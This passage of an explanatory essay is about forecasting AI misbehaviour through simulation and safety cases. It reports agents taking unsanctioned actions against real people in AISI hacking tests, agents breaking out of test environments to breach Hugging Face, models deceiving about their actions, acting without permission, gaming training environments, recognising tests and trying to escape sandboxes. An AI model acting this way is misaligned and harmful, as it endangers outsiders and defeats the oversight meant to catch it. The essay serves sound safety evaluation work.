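They applied this to releases in OpenAI's GPT-5 series, using about 1.3 million conversations in all. They tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour, including forbidden sexual content and deceiving users about tool use. GPT-5.2 took the simulated conversations for tests about as rarely as it did real ones.

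Across 60 pairs of predicted and real rates, the correlation was 0.91 on a logarithmic scale, and most predictions were within a factor of two to five of the real rate. Predictions can correlate well with real rates and still include large errors, as with the delivery robot's three older policies. The worst prediction for GPT-5.4 was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, while the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. The behaviour, using a web browser as a calculator while appearing to search, was fairly harmless.

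The method was most useful when behaviour changed. When the real rate of a kind of forbidden content rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5, the method predicted the direction correctly 92% of the time, compared with 54% for a standard set of difficult prompts. But for GPT-5.4, it did no better on average than assuming that every rate had not changed since the previous release.

To find the source of the errors, the researchers also had GPT-5.4 rewrite replies in its own real conversations, which removed any difference in start states. Most of the large errors remained, so they came mainly from differences between the simulated setup and the real one. Without those differences, the largest error would have been about 2.5-fold.

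To allow for a fivefold error, the booking system's owners would need to show a model rate below 0.2 in 1,000, which takes about 15,000 clean episodes. Allowing for a 21-fold error takes about 63,000. The actual error could be larger than either factor, and both factors come from misbehaviour much milder than a catastrophe. Williams and colleagues warn that a failure that happens once in 10 million conversations would probably not appear in a simulation of 1 million.

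Agents that use tools are harder to simulate, because each command can change what the next one finds. Testing an unreleased agent on live systems would avoid this problem but could cause the harm the test is meant to predict. The researchers used about 120,000 recorded coding tasks by OpenAI employees and had a language model simulate the tools. They gave it the original recording, a copy of the code from that time, a database of earlier commands and responses, and read-only access to network services. A language-model judge then compared a real continuation with a simulated one and had to pick the real one. It wrongly picked the simulated one 11.6% of the time when the simulator had none of these aids and 49.5% when it had all of them, close to the 50% expected from guessing. A more capable agent might still detect differences that this judge missed.

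### Nineteen real actions during AISI's tests

AISI's *Incident Report*, from August 2026, covers 122 runs of a hacking exercise with seven language models on two simulated networks connected to the live internet. AISI had deliberately allowed internet access so that agents could download tools, and had turned off the classifiers that block hacking. In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. In the most serious case, an agent used fake identities to press a volunteer to accept malicious code into an open-source project. The volunteer refused, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

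Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, in 9 of its 43 runs. GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in 1 of its 35 runs. The number of actions overstates the number of separate failures, because most of the actions were part of one sustained effort by a single agent. The runs were not fully independent either, since later agents found and used accounts that an earlier agent had left behind.

Sol's violation rate in AISI's work depends heavily on the test and on what counts as a violation. The highest figure in the table comes from Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026).

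| What counted | Where the agent acted | Rate for GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| Any attempt at an out-of-scope or prohibited action | AISI's hacking tests | 12.6% of runs |
| A supply-chain attack on an outsider | Tools simulated by a language model | 6.3% of runs |
| An unsanctioned action on the live internet | Simulated network with internet access | 1 of 35 runs (2.9%) |

The 6.3% and 2.9% rates come from different tasks with different obstacles, so they are not a matched comparison of simulation and reality. Agents in the live runs had to get past real websites' restrictions and human reviewers, while a language model played both roles in the simulation. The 2.9% is one run in 35, which is consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 0.1% to 15%. Neither figure applies to the public version of Sol, which has its classifiers on.

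The instructions may also have contributed. They listed the networks that agents were allowed to attack but, as OpenAI points out, didn't specify what agents were allowed to do on the open internet. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions led the agent to believe that no permitted solution existed. AISI can't yet tell when the agents were treating their targets as real.

A later simulated study agrees with the live runs in one respect. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026) found that most of the language models it tested sometimes took unsanctioned actions, and that Mythos 5 did so most often. This is encouraging for simulation, but the study came after the incident, and Souly and colleagues based their scenarios on known incidents. Such tests can measure a familiar failure in a new language model, but they can't show how well simulation would have predicted that failure.

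### Tests that reach the real world

The delivery robot can't leave its simulator, but a language-model agent under test runs on real computers that may be connected to the internet. Agents at two companies have reached real systems before anyone had decided they were ready to act in the real world. In July 2026, agents in one of OpenAI's internal hacking tests broke out of the test environment and breached Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI software and data. Anthropic's agents gained access to three organisations' systems because a configuration mistake had left a test environment connected to the internet.

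A test that could reach live systems is therefore already a partial transfer, and the owners need evidence that it is safe before starting it. For the booking agent, they should put the copied website on a network with no outside connection and have somebody watch the tests as they run. AISI's security team discovered its incident through general network monitoring, not through any system built to watch the test.

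Configuration mistakes can also spoil the measurement. In a newer AISI test, GPT-6 Astra and its successor GPT-6.2 Astra broke into a well-defended simulated company network in every completed run. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), a routing error let the agents reach protected services without first breaking into the outer machines. The network also had no staff responding to attacks and no real users. The perfect score may therefore be weaker evidence about attacks on a real company than it appears.

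### Safety cases before training continues

After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI paused some reinforcement learning for two weeks. It delayed its largest planned run until smaller runs had provided more evidence that the language model behaves as intended. Under a new rule, when an automated monitor reports a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff should pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026).

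In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring structured safety documents before any reinforcement learning run on its most advanced language models continues. Ideally these would be safety cases, the evidence-based arguments about risk used in aviation and nuclear power, but OpenAI calls that standard an aspiration for now. According to 卜's Chinese news report *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, someone outside the team that wrote the case must write a dissent, and each senior reviewer can veto the run. The report adds that training pauses automatically if a priority alert goes unanswered, and that developers must repair faulty training environments that let an agent score well by cheating and track whether the agent changes its behaviour when it recognises a test.

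These rules apply a test before training continues, whereas the robot's owners needed one mainly before moving it to the real world. Testing earlier makes sense if an agent might reach outside its training environment. By November, OpenAI said it had introduced safety cases and that it considered training without live internet access the responsible approach. Its strongest language models repeatedly try to break out of the sealed environment to test it.

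OpenAI also withheld GPT-6.1 Astra because internal tests showed it was more deceptive about its own actions than GPT-6 Astra and more likely to go ahead without permission, according to a Wall Street Journal report quoted by thezvi in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*. More training had not made the policy safer, just as the final version of the simulated humanoid was not its most reliable.

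### Testing the training process across many worlds

Every new version needs its own tests, and a sufficiently capable agent might defeat them. Adam Kalai, a safety researcher at OpenAI, suggests testing the process that produces the agents instead. In the talk Kalai, in *Evaluating Alignment Processes Rather than Models*, proposes the following:

1. Create many simulated worlds, each with its own artificial training data and inhabitants.
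2. Write a program for each world that determines whether the outcome counts as a failure, such as an AI taking control.
3. Run the whole training process from the beginning in each world, release the resulting agent there, and let the consequences play out.
4. Reject the process if it fails too often.

The guarantee is calculated as it is for a run of episodes without a failure, with each world counting as one episode. If the process succeeds in all 59 of 59 randomly drawn worlds, the owners can be 95% confident that it fails in fewer than 5% of such worlds. For a limit of 1 in 1,000, they would need 2,995 worlds, with a complete training run in each. Kalai acknowledges that the proposal is expensive and that he has no paper on it yet, though he based it loosely on a 2021 paper.

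An agent that has known only one simulated world might have less reason to treat it as a test, which could reduce the recognition problem. But the guarantee covers only new worlds drawn from the same distribution, so it applies to the real world only if the real world is a plausible draw from that distribution. Kalai argues that a wide range of worlds is safer than one detailed imitation, which gives no guarantee if it is wrong. He also warns that the worlds could be too simple or their definitions of failure too strict. As with the wet tile, adding more worlds won't reveal a danger that all of them leave out.
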